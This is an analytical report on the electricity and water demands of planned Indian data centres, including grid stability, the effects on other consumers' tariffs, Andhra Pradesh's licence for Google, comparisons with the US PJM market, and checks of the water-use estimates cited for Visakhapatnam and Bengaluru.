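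Data centres could ease the evening strain on the grid by using less power for a few hours. If they were drawing 21 GW, cutting a quarter of it would free about 5 GW. NITI Aayog's proposed demand-response rule would require larger sites to have the necessary equipment, and Texas already makes data centres either take part in such schemes or disconnect during shortages, according to Deccan Herald. How much they could cut depends on what their tenants do, since some work, such as processing card payments, cannot be delayed.

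### A small national share can be a large local one

The two Adani sites near Visakhapatnam that received environmental clearance in April would draw 1,626 MW from the grid, or 0.6% of India's record peak demand. Deccan Herald equates 13.6 GW with the demand of five Bengalurus. By that measure, the two sites would draw about three-fifths as much as Bengaluru, a city several times the size of Visakhapatnam, and the 6.5 GW that Andhra Pradesh wants around Visakhapatnam would be more than twice Bengaluru's demand.

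Data centres could add substantially to electricity demand in some states. Gujarat's target of 7.5 GW of data centres is about a quarter of the state's record demand of 29.8 GW, reached in October 2026. Around Mumbai, existing data centres would draw about 1.1 GW if they were full, and Amazon's campus in Thane could add 422 MW.

The Power Ministry generally attributes the small shortages of recent years to constraints in the states' transmission and distribution networks. It is adding lines, including one from the solar and wind farms of Khavda in Gujarat to Nagpur, which will help supply Maharashtra. That line will cost ₹24,819 crore and is due in May 2029, two years after Amazon's campus is forecast to open. Landowners along such routes often demand more compensation than the state offers, and the ministry has issued three sets of guidelines since June 2024 to deal with the problem.

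In April 2026 the CEA told Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Tamil Nadu to secure enough power for their data centres, so that a surge in demand would not disrupt supply across a state, according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts, central electricity body warns states* (2026). This warning is hard to reconcile with Prasad's assurance that the sector will matter little to overall demand, unless the CEA sees the danger as mainly local.

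Clusters can also destabilise the grid when they stop using power. If lightning strikes a line and the voltage dips briefly, data centres may switch to batteries to protect their servers. Samir Chandra Saxena, who heads the national grid operator, calls these "silent exits" and warned in February that 1–1.5 GW of demand could disappear at once. Power stations would then produce more than customers were using, the grid's frequency would rise, and some generators might shut down to prevent damage. A single dip could make all the data centres around one city switch to batteries together, but would be unlikely to affect them all if they were spread across ten states.

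Officials are discussing whether to locate data centres away from cities and closer to renewable power, The Indian Express reports. This would reduce the load on Mumbai's power lines. But data centres built away from the established hubs can form a new cluster, as in Visakhapatnam, and a remote campus still needs power at night, when solar panels generate none.

### What would settle it

The CEA is carrying out the 21st Electric Power Survey, its five-yearly study of future electricity demand. The ministry told the parliamentary committee that the survey will estimate demand from AI and large data centres, and that planners will use the results in the National Electricity Plan, which guides the construction of power stations and transmission lines. The ministry does not seem to have given a publication date for the survey.

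The survey would be more useful if the CEA matched applications across states, so that each campus counted once, and separated developers that have paid for a connection from those that have only signed a memorandum. It would also need to estimate how much power each cluster will draw year by year, particularly between sunset and midnight, because a single new national total would not help much.

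The CEA also needs meter readings from existing data centres. For the 26.3 GW forecast, assuming a load factor of 80% instead of 50% raises annual electricity use by 69 billion units. That is slightly more than all of India's data centres would use in 2035–36 if Karandikar's 2% were correct.

Planners are already making expensive decisions without this information. In June 2026, Rajasthan scrapped a tender for a 3,200 MW thermal power project after regulators and climate activists questioned whether the state needed it, then reissued the tender about two months later. A survey every five years is also too infrequent, because the industry's official forecast more than quadrupled in under 18 months. States already prepare ten-year power supply plans and are supposed to keep updating them, so they could revise their data centre figures each year as developers sign contracts or drop out.

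If the 2027 monsoon is normal and states still run short of power after sunset that autumn, the weak rains of 2026 will not fully explain the evening shortages. Every new data centre will then need a source of night-time power that India does not yet have.

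## Whether data centres raise other people's electricity bills

A data centre raises other customers' bills if it pays less than it adds to the cost of running the power system, and lowers them if it pays more. Prasada's promise that consumers will not pay more therefore depends largely on the tariffs, discounts and exemptions that states and their regulators give data centres. The effect so far must be tiny, because data centres use about 0.5% of India's electricity, but it could become noticeable in states planning several gigawatts of data centres.

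### How one large customer changes everyone's tariff

A discom's fixed costs, which it pays however much electricity it sells, make up 38–56% of its annual revenue requirement, according to CEA figures cited by Singh in *Why discoms want higher fixed-cost recovery and what it means for industry*. If a discom can serve a data centre partly with lines and power stations it already pays for, it spreads the same fixed costs over more units, and the average cost per unit falls for everyone.

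A data centre on the ordinary industrial or commercial tariff also pays into the cross-subsidy. According to *Electricity*, an April 2026 column in Business Standard, industrial tariffs were nearly 1.5 times the efficient cost of supply for much of the past decade.

But the discom must also buy more power to supply a new customer, and it has usually committed its cheapest sources already. The extra power is especially expensive after sunset. Higher demand can also raise the price of power that the discom would have bought anyway. If it buys 500 million units a year on a power exchange and demand from data centres raises the price by ₹2 a unit, it would pay ₹100 crore more a year, even if none of those data centres were its customers.

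New lines and substations add costs too. Over several decades, a transmission company recovers what it spends on them, plus a return for its investors, from everyone who uses the network. NITI Aayog's cost-sharing rule for grid works would limit this cost.

A discom also loses money if it contracts power for a data centre that never opens. If a state promises data centres cheap power but does not compensate the discom, the discom has to borrow. Other consumers may eventually pay the shortfall and the interest.

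### A discom with one new 500 MW customer

Suppose a discom sells 10,000 million units a year, and a 500 MW data centre applies for a connection. The data centre would use 3,504 million units a year if it ran at 80% of that load on average. The table shows how this could affect the discom's other customers. The figures are invented, and "cost" means everything the discom spends because of the data centre, including power, lines and interest.

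| What happens | Other customers, per year | Per unit they buy |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre pays ₹3 a unit above its cost | Gain about ₹1,051 crore | ₹1.05 less |
| The data centre pays ₹1 a unit below its cost | Lose about ₹350 crore | 35 paise more |
| The data centre never arrives, and the discom has contracted fixed costs of ₹2 for each unit it expected to sell | Lose about ₹701 crore | 70 paise more |

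If the regulator spread these amounts evenly, a household using 200 units a month would save ₹210 in the best case and pay ₹140 more in the worst. But regulators seldom spread costs evenly, and a discom in debt might keep a gain instead of passing it on.

A margin of ₹3 is optimistic for a customer that runs all night. Suppose the discom can buy power for ₹3 a unit during eight sunny hours and ₹7 during the other 16. A data centre with constant demand would cost an average of ₹5.67 a unit to supply, excluding any work on the grid. At a tariff of ₹7, it would contribute ₹1.33 a unit towards everyone else's costs. If night-time power rose to ₹9, the average would reach ₹7 and the contribution would disappear. The evening shortages of autumn 2026 could therefore affect other customers' bills as well as cause power cuts.

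A project can also raise bills at first and lower them later, because the discom may start paying for lines and generating capacity years before the campus is fully in use. A regulator that looked only at the early years would see a loss, while the developer could cite later gains that may not arrive.

### Who pays for a state's discount

The Electricity Act of 2003 allows a state government to make power cheaper for a group of consumers, but section 65 requires the state to pay the discom for the discount in advance. If the state does not pay, the discount has no legal effect and the regulator's full tariff applies. A discount of ₹1 a unit for the 500 MW data centre should therefore cost taxpayers about ₹350 crore a year and other electricity consumers nothing.

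States have often been late in paying discoms. In March 2026 the Andhra Pradesh Electricity Regulatory Commission told discoms, in its *Tariff for Retail Sale of Electricity during FY 2026-27*, to pursue the state government for subsidies and departmental bills unpaid from earlier years. Union power minister Manohar Lal has said that states should not promise free power unless they pay their subsidies on time, Down To Earth reported in *Centre proposes automatic tariff revisions to curb losses at state power firms*.

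State budgets also cover only part of the existing support for farmers and households. In 2023–24, budgets provided about ₹2.1 trillion, but the full gap between what the power cost and what these consumers paid was close to ₹4 trillion, according to Business Standard. Industrial and commercial customers, government grants and discom losses covered the rest. By law, a state should pay for its own discounts, but this record is a good reason to check that it has.

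The effect on other people's bills also depends on the form of the discount. Waiving electricity duty costs the state revenue but costs the discom nothing. Uttar Pradesh also exempts data centres from transmission and wheeling charges, the fees for using high-voltage and local lines, according to the International Bar Association. The lines still cost as much to build and maintain, so other users of the network will have to pay more unless the state reimburses the utilities.

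### When a data centre buys its power elsewhere

Large customers have a financial incentive to leave the discom and buy power through open access. A 2026 study by JMK Research and the India Green Steel Coalition, cited by Financial Express, found that renewable power cost ₹4.5–6 a unit in several states, while some steelmakers paid grid tariffs of ₹7–8. When these customers leave, discoms lose the cross-subsidy and also revenue that helps cover their fixed costs. Discoms recover most of those costs through the price of each unit, because fixed charges bring in only around 9–20% of revenue in many states.

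A factory might pay ₹8 a unit on average, made up of ₹1.20 in fixed charges and ₹6.80 in energy charges. Supplying that unit costs the discom ₹7, of which ₹3.50 is fixed. When the factory buys a unit elsewhere, the discom loses ₹6.80 in revenue but saves only ₹3.50, leaving it ₹3.30 short. Of this shortfall, ₹1 is the factory's contribution to the cross-subsidy and ₹2.30 is a fixed cost that the discom must still pay. The cross-subsidy surcharge can recover the ₹1, and the additional surcharge can recover the ₹2.30.

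A discom has not contracted any capacity for a new data centre that has never bought power from it, so there is little reason to charge that data centre the additional surcharge. The cross-subsidy surcharge is easier to justify, because a data centre that uses the same public grid as factories that buy from the discom would otherwise contribute nothing to the cross-subsidy.

Some customers keep their connection to the discom and buy elsewhere only when it is cheaper. Anujesh Dwivedi, a partner at Deloitte India, told Singh that many industrial and commercial consumers return to the discom during expensive peak periods. If a 500 MW data centre did this, the discom would have to supply another 500 MW on the evenings when power was scarcest. The CEA has proposed recovering more of the fixed costs from large consumers through fixed charges by 2030. This would help other customers, since a data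 centre would pay for the capacity reserved for it even when it bought power elsewhere or was half empty.

### Andhra Pradesh's licence for data centres

In April 2026 Andhra Pradesh went further than open access and offered data centre developers a deemed distribution licence, which lets a company buy power in bulk and distribute it within its own campus. A developer needs a connected load of at least 300 MW and can combine sites in the state to reach this, according to Sharma (2026) in *BT Explainer*. The cabinet approved a licence for Google's subsidiary Raiden Infotech, and analysts think other states may copy the policy, according to *Google Andhra discom bid may herald mega-scale power networks* in the Financial Express.

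The licensee can buy electricity from generators or power exchanges, or use its own power stations. At least 51% of its electricity must come from renewable sources, and it cannot sell power outside the licensed area. The licensee must also pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, The Indian Express reports. Prudhvitej Immadi, the head of the discom that serves Visakhapatnam, told ThePrint that licensees can use the state's grid to bring power to their campuses, so they will not need to build a separate network.

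This protects the discom's other customers from the two losses in the worked example. The discom does not contract for generation to supply Google's campus, so if the campus opens late or stays half empty, Google and its suppliers bear the cost. Only new projects qualify, so existing data centres cannot use a licence to leave the discom.

But other customers also lose the possible gain from having the local discom serve Google's campus. Licensees are exempt from both open-access surcharges. *Google as licensee ill-conceived*, an August 2026 opinion column in the Financial Express, calls the campus a potential "gold mine" for the discom, which has a peak load of about 4 GW and would eventually have gained another 1 GW from Google.

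India's 2016 tariff policy caps the cross-subsidy surcharge at 20% of the tariff the customer would otherwise pay. At a tariff of ₹7, Google could owe at most ₹1.40 a unit. A 1 GW campus running at 80% would use 7,008 million units a year, so the surcharge could raise up to ₹981 crore a year. The regulator expects the discom to collect only ₹160 crore from this surcharge and grid support charges in 2026–27, and estimates the discom's revenue gap at ₹3,773 crore. Google's surcharge could close about a quarter of that gap. Google would pay less each year than 1% of its planned $15 billion investment.

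The licence does not cause all of this loss. The state's incentive package already waives the surcharge on renewable power, which must be at least 51% of Google's supply, so the licence accounts for at most about ₹480 crore a year. Google might also avoid the surcharge through the exemption for "captive" power, which Chavaly explains is open to companies that own at least 26% of a plant and use at least 51% of its output. The licence also causes the discom no loss if Google would otherwise have gone to another state.

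The licence does not fully protect other customers either. Google may need backup power from the discom, and would have to sign a standby agreement for it. If the regulator sets the standby charge below the cost of keeping backup capacity available, other customers will pay the difference. Google will also compete with discoms for power on the exchanges, which can raise the price discoms pay in the evening.

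It is less clear who will pay for Google's use of the transmission network. Under the licensing policy, licensees pay the transmission charges that regulators approve. But Google's incentive package waives transmission charges, and Chavaly wrote in April that the state had not disclosed the fee or its terms. The state could settle this by publishing the charge and saying whether its budget will cover any waiver.

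The licence may not survive a legal challenge. The August column argues that the Electricity Act does not allow a state to create this kind of licence by executive order. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Indian Railways was a consumer, not a deemed distributor. A distributor must run a network and supply electricity to consumers in its area, but the railways used the power themselves, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Of India Holds That The Indian Railways Is Not A*. The court also found that the railways wanted the status mainly to avoid the two surcharges.

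That reasoning is a serious problem for Google if Raiden Infotech only supplies Google's own servers. Andhra Pradesh would have a better case if Raiden sold power to separate companies on the campus, because those companies might count as consumers. If the licence failed, Google would probably become an open-access customer and owe the surcharges, except on captive power or where the state had waived them. Sharma reported in May that Google had received the licence, but the August column treated it as pending.

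### What happened in the United States

The best evidence for Prasada's claim that data centres abroad take consumers' power and raise their bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions, normally three years in advance, in which power stations offer to be available when needed. All winners receive the same price, so a shortage raises payments to old power stations as well as new ones.

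PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 the following year and has stayed above that level in every auction since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In the July 2026 auction it reached the permitted maximum of $325, and the capacity PJM bought was worth $16.4 billion at that price (PJM, 2026).

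Joseph Bowring, the president of PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of that total, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, he put their share at $29.4 billion, or 46%. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, but household bills will not rise by that amount because businesses and data centres pay part of the cost. PJM also points out that customers whose suppliers own power stations or have separate contracts do not pay the auction price for that capacity.

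The monitor compares the actual auction with a hypothetical one without data centre demand. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of data centres, though it may slightly overstate that effect. With lower demand and prices, some old power stations might have closed, leaving less capacity for the auction to choose from.

Prasada's explanation is only partly right, even for PJM. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres, but about $6.2 billion of this was for data centres not yet built, as Utility Dive reported in January. These data centres were not taking power from anyone. Consumers were paying because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, including demand from data centres that companies might build by 2027.

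New supply has also been slow to arrive. Only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a place in the July auction, according to Power Magazine, although PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by about 2,000 MW since the previous auction. New Jersey's investigators found that investors were reluctant to build partly because they didn't know how many data centres would open or how PJM would change its rules.

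The evidence that data centres raise bills is much weaker for the United States as a whole. American electricity rates rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025 but were only 3% higher than in 2019, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) figures reported by Utility Dive. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, describes large rate increases alongside falling demand, as one would expect if utilities were spreading their fixed costs over fewer units of electricity. It notes that LBNL found similar results outside the PJM region. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after the first data centre opened in a group of American counties.

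These comparisons cannot prove that growth in demand lowers prices. Data centre companies look for places with cheap power and spare capacity, so demand may grow fastest where prices were already under control. The data in LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) also end in 2025, and PJM's first very high capacity price applied only from June 2025, so later data may show a larger effect.

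*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that recent price rises had several regional causes, including demand, grid repairs, extreme weather and fuel prices. Google's philanthropic arm supported the review, and Google benefits from its conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with LBNL's figures. Prasada's claim is well supported for PJM but not for the United States in general.

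### Making large customers pay for what they reserve

American regulators have begun to write separate tariffs for very large customers, so that households do not pay for capacity built for data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. In the worked example, if the data centre never arrived, a similar rule for fixed costs would reduce the loss from 70 paise a unit to about 11, provided the developer had signed the contract and given a financial guarantee.

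Bowring thinks PJM should go further. He wants data centres to arrange their own generation. For those that cannot, he wants PJM to hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts. In March 2026, companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises, but Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules.

Andhra Pradesh's licence resembles the first part of his proposal, since Google would arrange its own power. But because of India's cross-subsidy, a separate arrangement can protect households from new costs and still deprive them of money they would otherwise have received. Regulators could avoid this by requiring licensees to contribute to the cross-subsidy.

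### What carries over to India

A price rise on PJM's scale is unlikely to happen in the same way in India. Discoms buy most of their power under long-term contracts, and prices in existing contracts do not jump when a data centre opens. New demand mainly affects the price of new contracts and of power on the exchanges. India is also adding generating capacity much faster than PJM, although too little of it can run after sunset.

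The risk of paying for power for data centres that are never built applies in India almost unchanged, because official forecasts differ so widely. If discoms signed contracts to match the highest forecast and developers built half as much, the discoms would have to resell the surplus power or charge other consumers for it. Minimum payments from developers would reduce this risk, especially if developers had to commit to them before discoms signed their own contracts.

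India's high industrial tariffs are an advantage, because a data centre that pays the full tariff is more likely to help other consumers than one that pays only what it costs to supply it. States are giving up part of that advantage by offering discounts and waivers.

### Bills could rise anyway

Bills could rise for other reasons even if data centres helped to lower them. State-owned discoms already had large accumulated losses and owed ₹7.11 trillion by March 2025, according to Power Ministry figures in Financial Express. Regulators have also accepted around ₹3 trillion of discoms' past costs but not yet added them to tariffs, according to Mint's *Draft National Electricity Policy set for inter-ministerial consultation*. Recovering these costs over five years would add about 35 paise per unit before interest, based on India's 2025–26 consumption, which is as much as the loss from the underpaying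 data centre in the worked example. The increases would differ greatly between states.

The Power Ministry released a draft National Electricity Policy in January 2026 that could bring such increases forward. Under the draft, tariffs would rise or fall automatically with an index if a state regulator did not issue a tariff order on time. Regulators would have to set tariffs that cover costs in full and could no longer defer part of those costs to later bills. The ministry sent the draft to other ministries for comment in September.

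The draft would also pass changes in fuel and purchased-power costs on to consumers every month, with a stabilisation fund to soften the swings, according to *Draft Power Policy* (2026). If data centres raised evening power prices, the increase would then reach consumers' bills sooner, but it would be combined with the effects of a weak monsoon or expensive coal in the same monthly adjustment.

The draft would also exempt manufacturers, railways and metro systems from the cross-subsidy surcharge, which could shift some of the burden to other consumers, according to The New Indian Express' *Automatic tariff revision in Draft Electricity Policy*. But it would let regulators release discoms from their duty to supply customers that need more than 1 MW. A discom could then refuse a data centre that would not pay the full cost of its supply.

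In November 2026 the ministry proposed separate changes to consumer rules, under which most households would pay different rates at different times of day from April 2029, Mint reported. Google's campus is due to open less than a year before that. A family that used most of its electricity in the evening might pay more even if Google had no effect on its discom's costs.

Tariffs can also stay flat when a data centre raises discoms' costs. Andhra Pradesh did not raise tariffs for any group in 2026–27 because the state government agreed to pay the discoms' estimated revenue gap of ₹15,791 crore. If a data centre had added ₹350 crore to the discoms' costs, the state could have paid that too, using taxpayers' money and leaving household bills unchanged.

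"No increase" therefore has to mean no increase compared with what people would have paid without data centres. Suppose the average tariff rises from ₹7 to ₹7.60 a unit. Consumers cannot tell from their bills whether data centres contributed to the rise. If the tariff would have reached ₹7.80 without them, data centres have saved consumers 20 paise a unit. If it would have reached only ₹7.40, they have added 20 paise.

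### Which tariff orders would show the effect

The best places to look are state regulators' annual tariff orders, which set out what discoms expect to sell, spend and collect, and especially the later "true-up" orders, which replace those estimates with actual figures. Andhra Pradesh's regulator settled the accounts for 2024–25 in March 2026. Google expects to open its Visakhapatnam data centre in 2028–29, and if the regulator keeps to the same schedule, it will settle that year's accounts around March 2030.

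That order may show little about Google's effect on the discom's sales, because a licensee would not be an ordinary customer. The useful figures would be standby payments, the surcharge revenue the discom gives up, and any transmission charges the state waives. Orders for the state's transmission company would help show whether other users are paying for new lines.

Maharashtra may provide a clearer test, because the state-owned discom MSEDCL is expected to supply Amazon's campus in Thane. MSEDCL's orders for 2027–28 onwards should therefore include the extra power it buys and what Amazon pays for it, unless Amazon switches to open access. But MSEDCL supplies most of the state, so one campus would barely change its average tariff. The effect would be visible only if the regulator published data centres' sales, revenue and costs separately.

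Regulators already create special categories for some customers. Andhra Pradesh's regulator gave solar module manufacturers their own subcategory in 2026–27. It could do the same for data centres that buy from discoms, and ask each discom to calculate its costs with and without them, much as PJM's monitor does. Before approving a new generation contract, the regulator could also ask who will pay for it if the data centre does not come.

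## How much water data centres use and who would go short

A 1 GW campus in Visakhapatnam could use about 43 million litres of water a day (MLD) if it is cooled by evaporating water, or about 0.25 MLD if it isn't. Campaigners often quote figures for the first kind of cooling, while companies quote figures for the second.

### Four cooling systems

A data centre first moves heat away from the chips and then releases it outdoors, and the second step uses most of the water.

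**Evaporative cooling** sends warm water through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a tower evaporates about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. Operators also drain some of the water because minerals build up in it. If they drain a quarter as much as evaporates, the total is about 1.9 litres. With very hard water, they may drain as much as evaporates, which brings the total to about 3 litres.

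**Air cooling**, which Amazon plans for Thane, uses chillers with outdoor fans. They consume no water but need more electricity.

**Closed-loop cooling** circulates the same water or other coolant through sealed pipes and can release the heat through an air-cooled chiller or an evaporative tower. Malik and Elango (2026), in *Why India must plan for AI data centres' energy and water footprint*, point out that liquid cooling inside the servers usually takes very little water, but a site with cooling towers can still use a lot. An operator that promises a closed loop should therefore also say how the loop releases its heat.

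**Direct-to-chip cooling** pumps liquid through plates attached to the processors. AI makes this increasingly necessary because its racks draw more power. The head of a Bengaluru data centre firm said his cloud racks draw 10 kilowatts each and AI racks draw 130 (Rajshekhar, 2026, *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres*). The research firm Rystad Energy expects liquid cooling at the rack to let more data centres release their heat without evaporating water, although this works better in cold places (Down To Earth, *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*).

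### Saving water costs electricity

Operators measure their water efficiency by water usage effectiveness (WUE):

WUE = litres of water used on site in a year ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computers in that year

Companies don't all calculate water usage effectiveness (WUE) the same way. Some count the water they withdraw and others only the water they consume, meaning water that evaporates or is otherwise lost. The operator NTT withdrew about 414 million litres worldwide in 2023 and consumed 203 million, according to Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst*, so it could roughly halve its WUE by counting consumption instead of withdrawals.

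Rystad estimates that dry cooling saves about 2.15 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of computing but uses an extra 0.30–0.74 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The extra electricity appears to be lower at Amazon's sites. Its data centres in Jakarta, which is also hot, had a WUE of 2.85 and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.29 in 2025, according to AWS (2026). Those in Mumbai and Hyderabad, which use air-cooled chillers, had PUEs of 1.40 and 1.43, so they needed 0.11–0.14 kilowatt-hours more for each kilowatt-hour of computing. The comparison is rough, because the gap between Jakarta and Mumbai was only 0.02 the year before, and PUE also depends on the age of the buildings and how full they are.

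For 1 GW of computers at full load, Amazon's figures would mean an extra 110–140 MW of power and Rystad's 300–740 MW. Chillers work hardest on hot days, so some of this demand would come when homes are running air conditioners too.

### Testing the disputed figures

Dividing a data centre's claimed daily water use by its daily electricity use shows what kind of cooling the claim is based on. A 100 MW data centre at full load uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day.

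One of the most common Indian estimates is that data centres use about 26 million litres of water a year per megawatt. Mohit Kapoor, the sustainability adviser, gave Gupta this figure as a hydrologist's estimate. *Data centres turn to air cooling to ease India's water woes* (Das, 2026) gives 25.5 million and credits the Uptime Institute, which sets data centre benchmarks. An article reposted by The Water Network credits Deloitte with an estimate of 1.4 million litres a day for a 20 MW data centre, which also comes to 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt. All three figures probably come from the same estimate, although each is credited to a different source. The reposted article also equates 1.4 million litres with the daily needs of 27,000 urban households, but that is only 52 litres per household, less than India's rural norm for one person.

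CEEW has published two much lower figures. Its white paper with Systemiq cites an International Energy Agency figure of 2 MLD for a 100 MW data centre. Malik and Elango, also of CEEW, estimate that a data centre of that size with evaporative cooling uses 0.8 MLD.

| Claim | Litres per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 26 million litres a year per MW | 3.0 |
| Thane residents: 12 MLD for 422 MW | 1.2 |
| Amazon: 0.125 MLD for the same campus | 0.01 |
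| CEEW and Systemiq: 2 MLD for 100 MW | 0.8 |
| Malik and Elango: 0.8 MLD for 100 MW | 0.3 |

The calculation assumes that each site runs at full power all day. Thane's 422 MW includes cooling and other equipment, so at a PUE of 1.4 the residents' claim would work out to a WUE of about 1.7.

The residents' 12 MLD is therefore a reasonable estimate for a campus with evaporative cooling, but far too high for the one Amazon promises, which would use no cooling water. Amazon's figure is equally reasonable for that design. The estimate of 26 million litres is near the top of the range, though Amazon's Jakarta sites come close to it. Malik and Elango's figure looks too low for full evaporative cooling, because 0.3 litres would remove only about a fifth of the heat. That figure would suit a system that evaporates water only on hot days.

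### The 150 billion litres

The most widely quoted national estimate is that India's data centres use 150 billion litres of water a year. The BBC's *India's data centre boom confronts a looming water challenge* gives that figure for 2025 and a forecast of 358 billion litres for 2030. CEEW and Systemiq give the same figure for 2024 and credit it to Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm.

The estimate of 150 billion litres is almost certainly far too high. Malik and Elango put the sector's electricity use in 2024 at about 13 billion kilowatt-hours, so the estimate implies about 11.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporating that much water would remove several times more heat than the data centres produce. India has about 3% of the world's data centre capacity, but 150 billion litres would be two-thirds of the 222 billion litres that Rystad estimates data centres worldwide used directly for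 cooling in 2025. Amazon's data centres used just over 9 billion litres worldwide in 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Amazon Discloses 9 Billion Litres Of Data Centre Water Use In 2025* (2026).

Operators' reports, collected by Down To Earth, also point to a much lower total. STT, CtrlS, Sify and Nxtra reported a combined 1.35 billion litres or so in their latest figures for India. Adding NTT's worldwide withdrawals would bring the total to less than 1.8 billion. These five companies own about two-thirds of India's capacity, according to CEEW and Systemiq, so the whole sector would use around 3 billion litres at the same rate. The reports cover different years and don't all measure the same thing. Sify's figure also fell from 6.1 billion litres to 0.3 billion in one year, and the company gives no data to support its claims about water-free cooling.

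The upper limit is about 17 billion litres a year, which is what CEEW's 13 billion kilowatt-hours would require if every Indian data centre used evaporative cooling at a WUE of 1.8 and a PUE of 1.4. A range of 3 to 17 billion litres a year is more realistic than 150 billion. But water use could grow quickly. Malik and Elango expect electricity use to reach 57 billion kilowatt-hours by 2030, which would require about 73 billion litres on the same assumptions.

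Some operators understate the industry's use of water cooling. The head of Yotta, an Indian data centre company, told a Business Standard webinar that the Indian industry was "not using the water-cooled chillers at all". But another operator, CtrlS, says it saved about 120 million litres a year by switching from water-cooled to air-cooled systems, and a third, STT, says only that it prefers air cooling where water is scarce.

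### Bengaluru and the water-stress warning

Kapoor also cited an estimate that Bengaluru's data centres use 20 million litres of water a day, which is too high unless the city has far more capacity than the 170 MW Knight Frank counted at the end of 2025. With 170 MW, the data centres would have to use 4.9 litres per kilowatt-hour to reach that total, even if every server ran at full power. At a WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, they would use about 7 million litres a day.

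Either amount is less than 1% of Bengaluru's demand, which can reach 3,000 million litres a day. The Cauvery river supplies nearly 2,000 million of that, so many people depend on wells and tankers. Drawing a few million litres a day from one overused aquifer could dry up nearby wells while hardly affecting the city's total demand.

Kapoor and the BBC both cite an S&P Global warning that 60–80% of India's data centres will face high water stress this decade. The figure comes from *Beneath the surface*, by Laudisio, Cotran and colleagues, which matched the locations of 9,055 data centres worldwide with projected water demand and supply in each river basin. The paper gives this range for India and Australia together, as examples of fast-growing markets, not for India alone.

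The study shows that many Indian data centres are in places where people already compete for water. It doesn't show that the data centres cause the shortage, because it counts an air-cooled site in a dry basin the same as one with cooling towers. Its water-use figures also need care. In one example, a 5 MW data centre uses 3.8 billion litres a year, or about 86 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is not physically plausible for cooling.

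### One gigawatt in Visakhapatnam

The table compares Visakhapatnam's present shortfall of 70 MLD with the water that 1 GW of computers would use running day and night. The air-cooled row uses the rate in the April clearances for two of the Google-Adani sites.

| Cooling | Litres per kilowatt-hour | Water needed | Share of the city's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, typical | 1.8 | 43 MLD | 62% |
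| Evaporative, as at Amazon's Jakarta sites | 2.85 | 68 MLD | 98% |
| Air-cooled | 0.01 | 0.25 MLD | 0.4% |

At 80% load, the typical evaporative campus would need an average of 35 million litres a day over the year. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, told Down To Earth that annual water usage effectiveness (WUE) doesn't show peaks in demand, which can be particularly hard on local water systems.

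The Human Rights Forum's estimate of 40–60 MLD, reported in PC-Tablet's *HRF Warns Vizag Google-Adani Data Centre Poses Major Environmental Risk*, is therefore reasonable for 1 GW with evaporative cooling, but it doesn't fit the air-cooled design that Google now describes. In *Adavivaram data center SEAC has no jurisdiction*, the Forum also calls the figure of 0.307 MLD for the 512 MW Adavivaram site "implausible by orders of magnitude". That amount is plausible for toilets and gardens at an air-cooled site. But the Forum says the developer's environmental management plan describes no cooling system, which is a fair complaint.

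The other data centres planned around the city are a bigger concern. The state government told a reporter that 6.5 GW of data centres would need 3.25 thousand million cubic feet (TMC) of water a year with water cooling, according to The News Minute's *At Vizag people's convention on AI data centres*. This is about 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate is realistic. The state expects Google's air cooling and a desalination plant planned by Reliance to reduce this to about 2 TMC. That is still 155 million litres a day, more than twice the city's present shortfall.

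The state now expects the Polavaram project to bring the city 25 TMC of water a year, and has set aside 6 TMC of that for industry, including data centres. If the project is late, the state will have to delay the data centres, find another source or take water from existing users.

### Water used at power stations

Air cooling also shifts some water use to power stations, because coal-fired plants evaporate water to cool their steam. Suppose a campus gets 51% of its electricity from renewable sources that use almost no water, in line with Andhra Pradesh's rule, and 49% from a coal-fired station. Suppose also that the station uses 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, roughly what India's environmental norms allow newer plants.

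An air-cooled campus with 1 GW of computers and Mumbai's PUE of 1.40 would use only 0.25 MLD on site, but the power station would use about 49 MLD to supply it. With evaporative cooling and Jakarta's PUE of 1.29, the campus would use about 43 MLD and the power station about 46. Air cooling would therefore save nearly 40 MLD overall.

In the worst case, air cooling would save no water overall. If it used as much extra electricity as Rystad's highest estimate, and all of that came from coal, the power station would use an extra 2.2 litres of water for every 2.15 litres saved at the data centre. Air cooling might still help the city if the power station was in a wetter place or used seawater.

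The same arithmetic weakens Nara Lokesh's claim that a thermal plant uses nearly ten times as much water as a data centre. His estimate of 3 TMC for 6.5 GW, reported in Telangana Today's *Andhra govt allays fears over data centres affecting water supply to Vizag* (2026), comes to about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. A thermal plant that used 3 litres per kilowatt-hour would need only twice as much.

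### Who would go short

If a drought cut Visakhapatnam's supply from 410 to 328 MLD, the city would have 20% less water. If it also had to guarantee 43 MLD to an evaporative data centre, everyone else would have 285 MLD, or 30% less than now. Households that can afford tankers would cope better than those that can't, and if the city pumped more groundwater to make up the difference, nearby farmers could go short.

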